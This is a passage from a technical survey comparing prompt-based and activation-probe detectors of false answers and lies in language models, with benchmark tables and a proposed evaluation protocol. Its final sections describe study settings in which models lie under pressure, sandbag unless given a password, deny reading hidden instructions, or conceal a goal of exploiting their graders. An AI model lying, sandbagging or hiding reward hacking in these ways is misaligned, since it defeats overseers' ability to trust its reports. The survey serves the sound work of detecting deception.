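Cross-examination caught far more errors but used far more computation. Each examination took about seven questions, so three examinations took about twenty. Cohen and colleagues didn't test the natural alternative, which is to ask the original question twenty times. They did test a cutoff on GPT-3's token probabilities, tuned on labelled answers, and cross-examination did much better. On TriviaQA, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught, was 77.2, against 53.9 for the probabilities.

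Much of the benefit may come from repeating the examination. Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with a large improvement, but they compare examinations without follow-ups to the majority of three full examinations. Compared with a single full examination, leaving out the follow-ups lowered F1 by 0.2 to 3.9 points in the two pairings with complete figures, while taking the majority of three raised it by 3 to 10 points.

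The examinee also answers with its own claim in view, and Cohen and colleagues didn't test hiding it. In one failure, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and said eight again when the examiner asked how many it has. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one false answer during the questioning. Asking about related facts can expose a false answer that a model repeats every time, but only if the model's other answers contradict it.

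### Rebuilding the question from the answer

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) shows a model the answer and has it guess the question five times. It then measures how similar the guesses are to the real question, using an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. If a model invents the cast of a film, for example, the guessed questions may be about a different film.

The prompt contains example questions and answers in reverse order, so the model learns what kind of question to write. The next table compares the method's AUROC with that of SelfCheckGPT's prompt, which checks a text against fresh samples. The two tasks are naming a film's cast and naming a book's author and year.

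| Model that answered | Task | SelfCheckGPT | Same model rebuilds the question | Three models rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Films | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| | Books | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 7B | Films | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| | Books | 0.784 | 0.761 | 0.822 |
| Llama 2 13B | Films | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.842 |
| | Books | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.807 |

When the same model does both jobs, the method is only slightly better than SelfCheckGPT, and in one case it is worse. Most of the larger gains for the Llama models come from also using other models. This is still prompting, but it gives the detector access to more knowledge.

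The method works only if only one question fits the answer. Many questions have the answer "1852", so that answer would look suspicious even when it is true. A false answer can also lead back to the original question. If a model gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, a model given "Jeddah" will probably produce a question about the capital of Saudi Arabia.

### Scoring claims with and without Wikipedia

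FActScore is a measure of how factual a model's writing is. For one text,

FActScore = (claims that the source supports) / (all claims)

Min and colleagues average this over the texts a model writes, leaving out refusals. When people checked the claims against Wikipedia, GPT-3's successor InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The measure rates models, but the verdicts on single claims can be used to detect false ones.

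Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also automated it. One version shows a model the claim and asks "True or False?", which is a judge prompt for single facts. Another retrieves passages from Wikipedia before asking. The table gives F1 scores for finding unsupported claims. A checker that flags every claim is a useful comparison because it gets a high F1 when most claims are unsupported.

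| Checker | Uses Wikipedia | InstructGPT's claims | ChatGPT's claims | PerplexityAI's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every claim | No | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Llama 7B | No | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| ChatGPT | No | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama 7B | Yes | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

Without Wikipedia, neither model clearly beat flagging every claim. ChatGPT accepted 90% of the claims in its own biographies, although only 58% were supported. A badly placed cutoff could explain some of this, but the models also lacked the facts. They accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although he is Canadian. Current models know more, but the gap shows that FActScore's results with Wikipedia would be a misleading baseline for prompting alone.

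Later versions mostly keep the look-up. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that keeps the original assumptions, including that every claim matters equally. That may be acceptable in a biography, but a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong date. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about animal health, weights claims by risk instead.

### Combining the verdicts

A checker that is accurate on single claims can be poor on whole answers. Suppose it flags 5% of true claims and catches 80% of false ones, and a system flags an answer if any of its claims is flagged. If the verdicts are independent, an answer with five true claims passes only if all five pass, so the chance of a false alarm is

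1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

If four claims are true and one is false, as in the Lovelace biography, the answer escapes only if the checker misses the false claim and passes the other four. The chance of a flag is

1 − 0.20 × 0.95⁴ = 84%

That is slightly more than 80%, because the checker sometimes misses the false claim but flags a true one. In those cases it correctly marks the answer as false but misidentifies the error.

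| Claims in the answer | Flagged if all are true | Flagged if one is false | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 23% | 84% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 40% | 87% | 0.74 |
| 35 | 83% | 97% | 0.57 |

ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of fully correct texts of that length, the checker could flag only about 0.15% of true claims, and a cutoff that strict would miss many false ones.

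In practice, a model's verdicts on different claims are correlated. A model that has little information about Lovelace may mark every claim about her as false, which concentrates false alarms in a few answers. With perfect correlation, only 5% of fully true answers would be flagged, regardless of their length. Correlation can also hide errors. A model that confuses two people with the same name may confirm every false claim in a biography, so several false claims don't necessarily give the checker several chances to catch an error.

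Softer rules are possible when each claim has a score. Suppose four claims have a 0.95 chance of being true and one has 0.10. Their average is 0.78, which looks safe, while the lowest score is 0.10. The harmonic mean is

5 / (4/0.95 + 1/0.10) = 0.35

so with a cutoff of 0.5, it rejects the answer. If the doubtful claim had 0.40 instead, the harmonic mean would be 0.75 and the answer would pass, although its lowest score is below the cutoff. This makes the harmonic mean less sensitive to a single mistaken verdict. But it also dilutes errors in long answers. With nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.10, it rises to 0.51, and the answer passes.

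### When splitting makes the check worse

Checking each part of a statement separately can catch an error that support for the other parts would hide. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes checkers that accept a three-part claim because the evidence strongly supports two of the parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same problem when a claim isn't split into small enough parts.

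In practice, splitting often doesn't help. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared checking whole texts with checking texts split in three different ways. The checkers looked for evidence on Wikipedia or Google. The table gives their balanced accuracy in percent. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to judge whether a document supports a claim.

| Text | Checker | Whole | FActScore's split | VeriScore's split | WiCE's split |
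|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 56.9 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| ChatGPT's answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 57.9 | 67.3 | 64.4 |

The biggest losses came from FActScore's prompt, which splits texts into the most pieces. Earlier, *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. It recommended against splitting until doing so clearly improved accuracy.

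Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove the context needed to check them. One of FActScore's sample splits turns a sentence about an actor's first film into several claims, including "He made his acting debut in the film." Nobody can check that without knowing who he is and which film it was. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted. Only one misstated the original, but 13 (3.2%) made no sense on their own. At that rate, a biography with 35 claims would contain about one such claim.

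**Badly cut claims.** Another sample split, of a sentence about a music producer, includes "He is successful" and "Willie Nelson is an artist". The first is an opinion and the second is hardly in doubt, but each gives the checker another chance to raise a false alarm. *DecMetrics* (2025) attributes a slight loss of accuracy to such inessential claims combined with a rule that every claim must have support. A manual review for *VetScore* found problems in 11 of 120 splits, including five that slightly changed the meaning, though correcting the splits hardly changed the final scores.

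There isn't always one correct way to split a sentence into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators got different numbers of claims from the same sentence in 66 of 277 cases.

In some cases, much of the accuracy lost by checking an answer in parts comes from errors in how the answer was split. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for errors in FActScore's splits of ChatGPT's answers and used the feedback to revise the splits, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its result for whole answers.

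Checking claims separately can miss an error in the relation between them. For example, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry before she won the Nobel Prize in Physics" is false because she won the physics prize first. But a checker that splits the sentence into one claim per prize will accept both claims, since she won both prizes. The same can happen with causes and comparisons. A careful split includes the relation as a separate claim, but that claim is almost as complicated as the original sentence.

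Hu and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off. If *A* is a checker's accuracy and *E* the share of verdicts spoiled by splitting and extra searches, splitting pays when

*A*(parts) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(whole)

leaving aside the errors from searching for the whole text. A weak checker that is right on 75% of whole texts and 90% of single claims can tolerate an *E* of up to 17%. A strong one that goes from 88% to 92% can tolerate only about 4%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure *E* directly, but they tested the idea by joining up to nine sentences and splitting the result into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The smallest claims aren't necessarily the easiest to check, as Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing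 Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, also found.

Checkers that look things up also have the problem of matching the evidence to the claims. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this with the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on rumours from Twitter. F1 rose from 0.564 without splitting to 0.627 when the model saw each part with its own evidence and a correct human verdict on that part. With the matched evidence but no verdicts, F1 was 0.549, lower than without splitting. Matched evidence alone was therefore not enough in this test, although they conclude that splitting works if the evidence is well matched. On a larger set of claims from many fields, splitting without matched evidence or verdicts lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

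The effect also depends on what counts as an error. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, with access to a reference answer. When answers had to be complete, splitting them into claims was less accurate than a single overall judgement, because checking the claims in an answer does not show what it leaves out. On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, splitting was competitive with a single judgement, and significantly better for two judges.

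These comparisons all gave the checker documents or a reference answer. A check that uses only prompting avoids bad search results, but splitting the answer can still lose context and the relations between parts, and false alarms still accumulate across the parts.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

Unlike the methods so far, the one in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that aren't about the content of the answer. After a suspected lie, the researchers ask the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation each time so that no reply affects the next. Of these, 24 are about lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie, and 10 are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 are ambiguous or meaningless. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each reply a weight, turns the 48 replies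 into a probability that the model lied.

The detector needs only text from the model, but it isn't a pure prompting baseline because its classifier needs training. The researchers trained it on 1,792 answers that GPT-3.5 gave after instructions to lie or to be honest, though as few as 30 were enough for an AUROC above 0.9 on the same kind of lie. The answers were easy to label because the model normally answered these questions correctly, so a false answer counted as a lie.

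The classifier's AUROC was above 0.99 on GPT-3.5's lies about new topics. Without retraining, it scored 0.88 on Alpaca 7B and 0.80 on Vicuna 7B, two small open models. The classifier scored 0.76 on role-plays that gave GPT-3.5 a reason to lie without telling it to, such as selling a phone with poor battery life. It scored 0.42, worse than guessing, when a user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies raised that last score to 0.74.

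A direct question was useless by comparison. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when the researchers asked "Did you just lie?" in the same conversation.

The detector seems to pick up whether the model is likely to lie next more than whether its last statement was false. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how often the model lied in later replies. It could raise a false alarm when a prompt told the model to lie but the model hadn't yet done so, and it could miss a lie if the model was told to be truthful from then on. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It would therefore miss most honest mistakes, because being wrong about where Ada Lovelace died shouldn't change how a model answers unrelated questions.

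## Prompting compared with trained detectors on honest mistakes

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their lie detector on a model's replies, but most trained detectors use its activations. The usual kind is a probe, and training one takes five steps:

1. The subject model answers a set of questions.
2. A person or program compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it true or false.
3. A program saves the activations from one layer at one token of each answer. For a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is typically a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*.
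4. Logistic regression finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* with which the formula below best fits the marks.
5. The researcher picks the layer and token that work best on held-out answers, then tests the probe on new ones.

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

*w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. For example, if the two activations are 2 and −1, their weights are 0.5 and −1, and *b* is −1, then *w*·*h* + *b* = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so P(false) is 0.73. The calculation takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computed the activations when it wrote the answer.

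A probe uses labelled answers and activations, which a plain judge prompt lacks. When a probe outperforms the prompt, it matters whether the labels or the activations explain the improvement. A prompt can also use labels, as examples or to choose its wording and cutoff, but no prompt gives access to activations.

### Tests on familiar questions

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on up to 10,000 answers from each of ten datasets. The table shows AUROCs for two assistant models on trivia, on maths problems and on WinoBias, which tests whether a model relies on job stereotypes to decide who a pronoun refers to. Token scores are the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities.

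| Detector | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | Mistral 7B: WinoBias | Mistral 7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B: WinoBias | Llama 3 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Lowest token score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
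| Probe, last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The "exact answer" is the part of a reply that makes it right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A probe at that point had the highest score in every column, leading by 4 points on Llama's trivia answers and by about 30 on WinoBias. A probe at the last token, the usual choice, scored 0.71 on Mistral's trivia answers, compared with 0.66 for plain P(True) and 0.74 for P(True) with the exact answer. Finding the exact answer sometimes took an extra prompt to a language model, and the researchers dropped any reply where this failed.

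The most surprising result is that the end-of-question probe beat P(True) in all six columns, even though it reads activations from before the model has written anything. It must be detecting which questions the model tends to get wrong, because there is no answer yet to examine. This is fairly easy to learn from thousands of labels. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions might learn some of it too.

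Probes also detect something about the answer itself. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe rated most likely to be right. Because all 30 answered the same question, knowing that the question was hard couldn't help choose among them. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. This is good evidence that activations contain information about truth that a vote over the samples does not capture.

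### Probes that predict semantic entropy

A probe can also learn without true-or-false labels on the answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each training question once and saved the activations. They then drew ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and calculated their semantic entropy. The probe learned to predict from the activations whether the entropy was high or low, so at test time it needs only one answer.

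The researchers compared entropy probes with ordinary probes trained on labelled answers, using five models and four question sets. On familiar questions, the two performed about equally well, with average differences between −2.0 and +2.8 points of AUROC. When the probes were trained on three sets and tested on the fourth, the entropy probes scored about 8 to 10 points higher on short answers, and 2 and 6 points higher in two tests on full sentences.

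Both prompting baselines, semantic entropy itself and a P(True) prompt containing sampled answers and judged examples, did better than either kind of probe on the unfamiliar sets. P(True) usually did about as well whether or not its examples came from the same set as the test questions. However, both baselines needed ten extra answers per question, while the probes needed none.

The probe needs sampling only during training. Training on 2,000 questions takes 20,000 samples, as many as ordinary semantic entropy would use to check its first 2,000 test answers. The probe therefore takes more computation than direct sampling if only 200 answers need checking, but saves almost all of it if there are millions.

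Like semantic entropy, the entropy probe probably can't catch false answers that a model gives every time. Ordinary probes don't have this limit, and they detected such errors better than P(True) in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

### Tests on unfamiliar questions

When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets, most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the lowest token score, which needs no training. The comparison even favoured the probes, because it counted any AUROC below 0.5 as one minus that value. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

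*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared a probe on Llama 2 7B with a judge prompt that contained worked examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Probe's training data | Test data | Probe | Judge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 63.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54.4 | 63.3 |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | The same eight | 69.2 | 64.8 |
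| All of these, including the eight | The same eight | 79.1 | 68.7 |

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA beat prompting by 19 points on that dataset but trailed it by 9 elsewhere. Training on many kinds of task restored the probe's lead. The variety of tasks mattered much more than the number of labels, since ten labelled answers per dataset worked about as well as 800. Ten per dataset is about 410 labels in total, fewer than many single-dataset probes use.

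Many of the false answers in this study were wrong options from multiple-choice tests or were written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, rather than being the model's own mistakes. A probe can learn the style of such answers as well as their falsehood. On one set of news summaries, the probe's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 95.9% when its training included that set, while the judge prompt stayed at 66.0%. Some of that rise may come from features of the artificial errors.

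*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used models' own answers and included a sampling baseline, SelfCheckGPT with 15 samples at a temperature of 0.7. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for finding false answers and for finding true ones.

| Detector | TriviaQA | MMLU | Natural Questions | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
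| Judge prompt | 67.7 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 76.3 | 59.8 | 69.8 | 74.4 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 77.1 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| Probe trained on the other three | 73.9 | 56.2 | 65.8 | 67.5 |

When trained on labels from the same dataset, the probe outperformed SelfCheckGPT on all four datasets, though by only about one point on TriviaQA and HaluEval. Without those labels, it did worse than SelfCheckGPT on all four. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because the researchers tuned SelfCheckGPT's cutoff on labelled answers from each test dataset.

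The paper's own method trains a second probe on the model's verdict about its answer. If the model accepts its answer, the answer and the verdict are both right or both wrong. If it rejects the answer, exactly one of them is right. Training the two probes to respect this rule raised the ordinary probe's average macro F1 by about 1 to 1.5 points on familiar data and about 3 points on unfamiliar data. Judge prompts can therefore improve a trained detector even when they perform worse than it does.

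### Reworded statements

A detector can also fail because the wording is unfamiliar. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to statements, changed their word order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They tested linear probes and small neural networks, both trained on activations, as well as P(True) with six examples. They retrained the probes on the altered statements, so the results don't just reflect a mismatch between training and test data.

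On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, all three detectors started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, but got worse as the text became less probable to the model. P(True) declined fastest, with a standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural network. Translating the statements worsened detection more than expected from its effect on the text's probability.

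The neural network's AUROC fell much more steeply for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for smaller versions, while P(True) was slightly more robust on the larger model. It is therefore unclear which method would be more robust on today's largest models.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle. The decline was about as steep on questions the model answered correctly in their original form, which fits that view. But heavy typos also make a statement harder to read, so a detector could fail even if the model's knowledge were intact.

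### Putting the labels into the judge

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained the judge itself. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets to predict whether an answer was right. In one version, which was in effect P(True) with training, they kept an ordinary judge prompt with two possible replies and trained the model so that the probabilities of those replies matched the grades.

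The tests used MMLU questions, both with and without the answer options. Training on a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the baselines, including one that sampled ten answers and grouped them by meaning. On every model, untrained judge prompts and stated confidence did worse than the weakest fine-tuned model. A probe on an unchanged model was good enough for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended answers required changing the model's weights. Even then, AUROC averaged only about 0.72 across six models in one test.

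The untrained prompts in this comparison had no labelled examples, so the result shows how much a thousand labels and some training help, not the limit of what prompts can do. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a capable model can learn to judge other models' answers. The model being tested can therefore be closed, as long as somebody can fine-tune another model to judge its answers.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

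Sometimes a model gives a high probability to a false answer while a probe on its activations correctly rates the answer as false. Some researchers have compared this to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two old models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and distinguished three cases:

- The model's output is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure. The researchers call this confabulation.
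- The probe and the output do well on different questions. They call this heterogeneity.
- Both are confident, and only the probe is right. They call this "deception", but don't mean that the model intends to deceive.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors. The probes' main advantage was better calibration.

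For GPT-J, the probe was right on 62.5% of yes-or-no search questions, compared with 61.8% for the model's own output. The figures were 88.6% and 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on the CREAK claims. Averaging the probe and the output, with weights chosen on 500 validation questions, raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%, so the output contained some information that the probe had missed.

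The researchers note that the probes learned from many labelled examples while the outputs used none, and that they tried only one prompt format per experiment. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labelled questions, its output scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on science questions and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on the yes-or-no questions. What looked like knowledge hidden in the activations was therefore at least partly an effect of training on labels.

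### Labels from word overlap

Every AUROC depends on which answers are labelled false. Many studies label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. It divides the length of this series by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into an F1 score. A common rule marks an answer false if the score is below 0.3.

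Suppose the reference is "Riyadh" and the model writes "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Riyadh." One word in seven matches, so the fractions are 1/7 and 1, and the score is

2 × (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25

A rule that scores answers by their word overlap with the reference can mark a true answer as false or a false answer as true. For example, if the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model writes "1 October 1989", two of the three words match, and the rule accepts the false answer with a score of 0.67.

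*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared these ROUGE-L labels with the verdicts of a judge model, GPT-4o mini, and with human verdicts on 200 of Mistral 7B's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked false were false, compared with 74% for the judge model. Each method flagged 96% of the false answers. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably score better on a random sample.

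The study then scored the same detectors with both kinds of label. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three question sets. EigenScore and effective rank use activations but need no training. The study calls average token probability "perplexity".

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B: word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B: judge model | Mistral 7B: word overlap | Mistral 7B: judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
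| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Average token probability | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

A detector that uses activations ranks first for both models with word-overlap labels, but semantic entropy ranks first for both with the judge model's labels. A paper could therefore report either method as the best from the same answers and scores.

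The largest change was for average token probability on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31% relative to the original score. *The Illusion of Progress* reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score.

### Answer length as a hidden cue

Word overlap penalises long answers, as the Riyadh example shows. Writing "Riyadh" six times would lower the score to 0.29, just below the cutoff. A detector that responds to length will therefore seem to detect false answers when it is partly detecting long ones. The risk is greater for a trained probe, because it is both trained and tested on the faulty labels.

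In *The Illusion of Progress*, simple length measures, such as the average length of the sampled answers and how much it varies, often matched or beat more complicated detectors. Length can be a genuine clue if a model writes more when it is unsure. But a detector that needs activations or ten samples should do better than a word count, and few papers test whether it does.

Worked examples of how to format answers reduce the problem. With five examples, the gap between the two kinds of label mostly narrowed. The examples also changed the detectors' AUROCs under the judge model's labels. For Llama, the AUROC of entropy calculated from token probabilities rose from 0.617 to 0.759, which is larger than the difference between most competing detectors.

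### Baselines that start at a disadvantage

Some comparisons leave out prompting. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of probes from every layer and reports the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 model-benchmark pairs. Its main comparison includes other classifiers that use internal states, but no judge prompt and no count of agreeing samples, so the result doesn't show whether a probe is better than a prompt. It is useful for choosing between probes, because it shows that learning a separate weight for each layer adds almost nothing.

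Comparisons that include a judge prompt often don't tune a cutoff for it. In Mi and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B's MMLU answers, SelfCheckGPT got a tuned cutoff, but the judge prompt allowed only a yes or no answer. The judge prompt had an accuracy of 61.8% and a macro F1 of 42.3. A judge that gave every answer the same verdict and was right 62% of the time would have a macro F1 of 38, so this one probably gave almost every answer the same verdict. Its token probabilities might still have ranked the answers well.

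The judge is also usually the subject model itself, which may be small. In the same study, the ordinary probe beat the judge prompt by an average of 27 points for Mistral 7B, 13 for Llama 3.1 8B, 7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 5 for Qwen 2.5 32B. All four models date from 2024, and the gap could well be smaller for current ones. A user who has only text can send the answer to a stronger judge, so the subject model's own verdict is a fair baseline only if the rules exclude other models.

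Sampling baselines also perform worse with few samples, because agreement among a few samples is noisy. A trained detector could beat a baseline that uses only two or three samples without having a better signal.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Whether a detector beats the baseline depends on how many labels and how much access and computation each has. In Mi and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four datasets, the probe scores highest, with a macro F1 of 73.9, when it has access to the weights and labels from the test dataset. If its labels come only from other datasets, it falls to 65.8, below the 70.1 from 15 samples with a tuned cutoff. Of the three methods, only the judge prompt, at 61.2, needs no weights or labels and only a single short query.

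The following procedure makes the budget explicit. The numbers are reasonable defaults for short factual answers, not thresholds that any study has established.

1. **Fix the budget.** For example, allow each detector 1,000 labelled answers and state whether it may use token probabilities, activations or another model. Set a limit on extra tokens per answer.
2. **Label by meaning.** Have a judge model compare each answer with the reference, and have people check 200 randomly chosen verdicts. The judge model should see the reference answer, and no detector should.
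3. **Split the labels by question.** Use 800 for training probes and supplying examples to prompts, and 200 for choosing layers, wordings and cutoffs. Keep the test questions separate from both.
4. **Run cheap baselines first.** These are answer length, a classifier trained on the text of the questions, and token probabilities if they are available.
5. **Run the prompting baselines.** Include stated confidence, P(True) with no examples and with 20, agreement or semantic entropy, and the average of agreement and stated confidence. For long answers, add a check of separate claims.
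6. **Give sampling a fair chance.** Start with K = 10 and a temperature of 1, try 0.5 and 0.7 on the 200 held-out answers, and report results for K = 2, 5, 10 and 20.
7. **Tune the prompts as carefully as the probe.** Compare about ten wordings and several sets of examples on the 200 held-out answers. Then fit a logistic regression that combines the prompting scores, using the same 800 labels as the probe.
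8. **Match the computation.** Count the tokens each detector reads and writes, and spread the cost of training over the number of answers it will check. If a new detector uses ten samples, compare it with baselines that use ten samples or a judge that reasons at similar length.
9. **Report an interval for the difference.** Redraw the test questions at random, with replacement, at least 1,000 times, and recalculate both AUROCs each time. For a single AUROC near 0.80, the 95% interval is roughly ±0.06 with 100 true and 100 false answers, and ±0.02 with 1,000 of each.
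10. **Test on unfamiliar data.** Use at least one dataset from a different subject and a reworded version of the original questions, without retuning anything. Report separate results for false answers that the model repeats in every sample, because an average can hide a complete failure on them.

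## Prompting compared with trained detectors on lies

A model that lies has a better answer than the one it gave, and a detector can try to elicit that answer. The simplest way is to ask the question again without whatever led the model to lie.

### Asking again without the pressure

In the WiFi example, every repeat of the prompt includes the user's plan to steal a password, so the model may keep giving the wrong answer. It answers correctly when asked only about the tools, without the plan. The table gives invented figures for the share of ten samples that match the answer being checked.

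| Answer being checked | Same prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest mistake that varies | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Honest mistake that the model always repeats | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lie | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Measuring agreement under the same prompt detects only mistakes that vary between samples, while measuring it under the neutral prompt also detects lies. Comparing the two columns helps to tell lies from mistakes, because only the scores for lies change much.

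One neutral answer and one answer under pressure aren't enough to identify a lie. If a model gets a hard question right 60% of the time whatever the prompt, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that it answers correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly under pressure. Wang and colleagues, who measured honesty by comparing such answers, drew 20 neutral samples per question and kept only the questions the model got right at least 75% of the time.

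Someone also has to recognise the pressure and remove it. This is easy when the pressure is a sentence about stealing a password, but much harder when the model lies because of its training, since it may then give the same false answer in every ordinary conversation. A prompt that encourages honesty can help. When Wang and colleagues used one on a model trained to hide a goal, the chance of getting at least one honest answer in four samples was about the same as the single-sample honesty rate of their best specially trained model. An auditor still has to work out which of the four to believe, but a confession gives them something specific to check.

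Neutral re-asking is hard to test fairly, because researchers often use the same neutral question to decide which answers are lies. Wang and colleagues used it to choose the WiFi question and others like it. A detector that put the neutral question to Claude again would score almost perfectly, because the researchers had already removed the questions on which it would fail. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues also started their labels from a neutral question in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). So did the organisers of Cadenza Labs' lie-detection competition, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), who measured beliefs in contexts without pressure to lie. On such tests, a high score for neutral re-asking would mainly show that the model's neutral answers are stable.

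Judge prompts get some of the same advantage. Choosing only questions that the model can answer removes the false answers it is least able to recognise, so a judge's score on lies is weak evidence of how well it would detect honest mistakes.

### Five settings with Claude

Wang and colleagues compared detectors on lies with several different causes.

| Setting | What the model lies about | Why it lies |
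|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Multiple-choice questions | The user announces a harmful purpose |
| MASK | Facts that it states correctly elsewhere | The prompt gives it a role with a reason to lie, such as campaign staffer |
| Password Lock | Maths problems | Training to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Whether it can read an encrypted instruction | Training to follow such instructions and deny knowing about them |
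| Auditing game | Its goals | Training to exploit flaws in the models that grade it, and to conceal this |

The first two settings use the public Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two use versions of it with extra training, and the last uses a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

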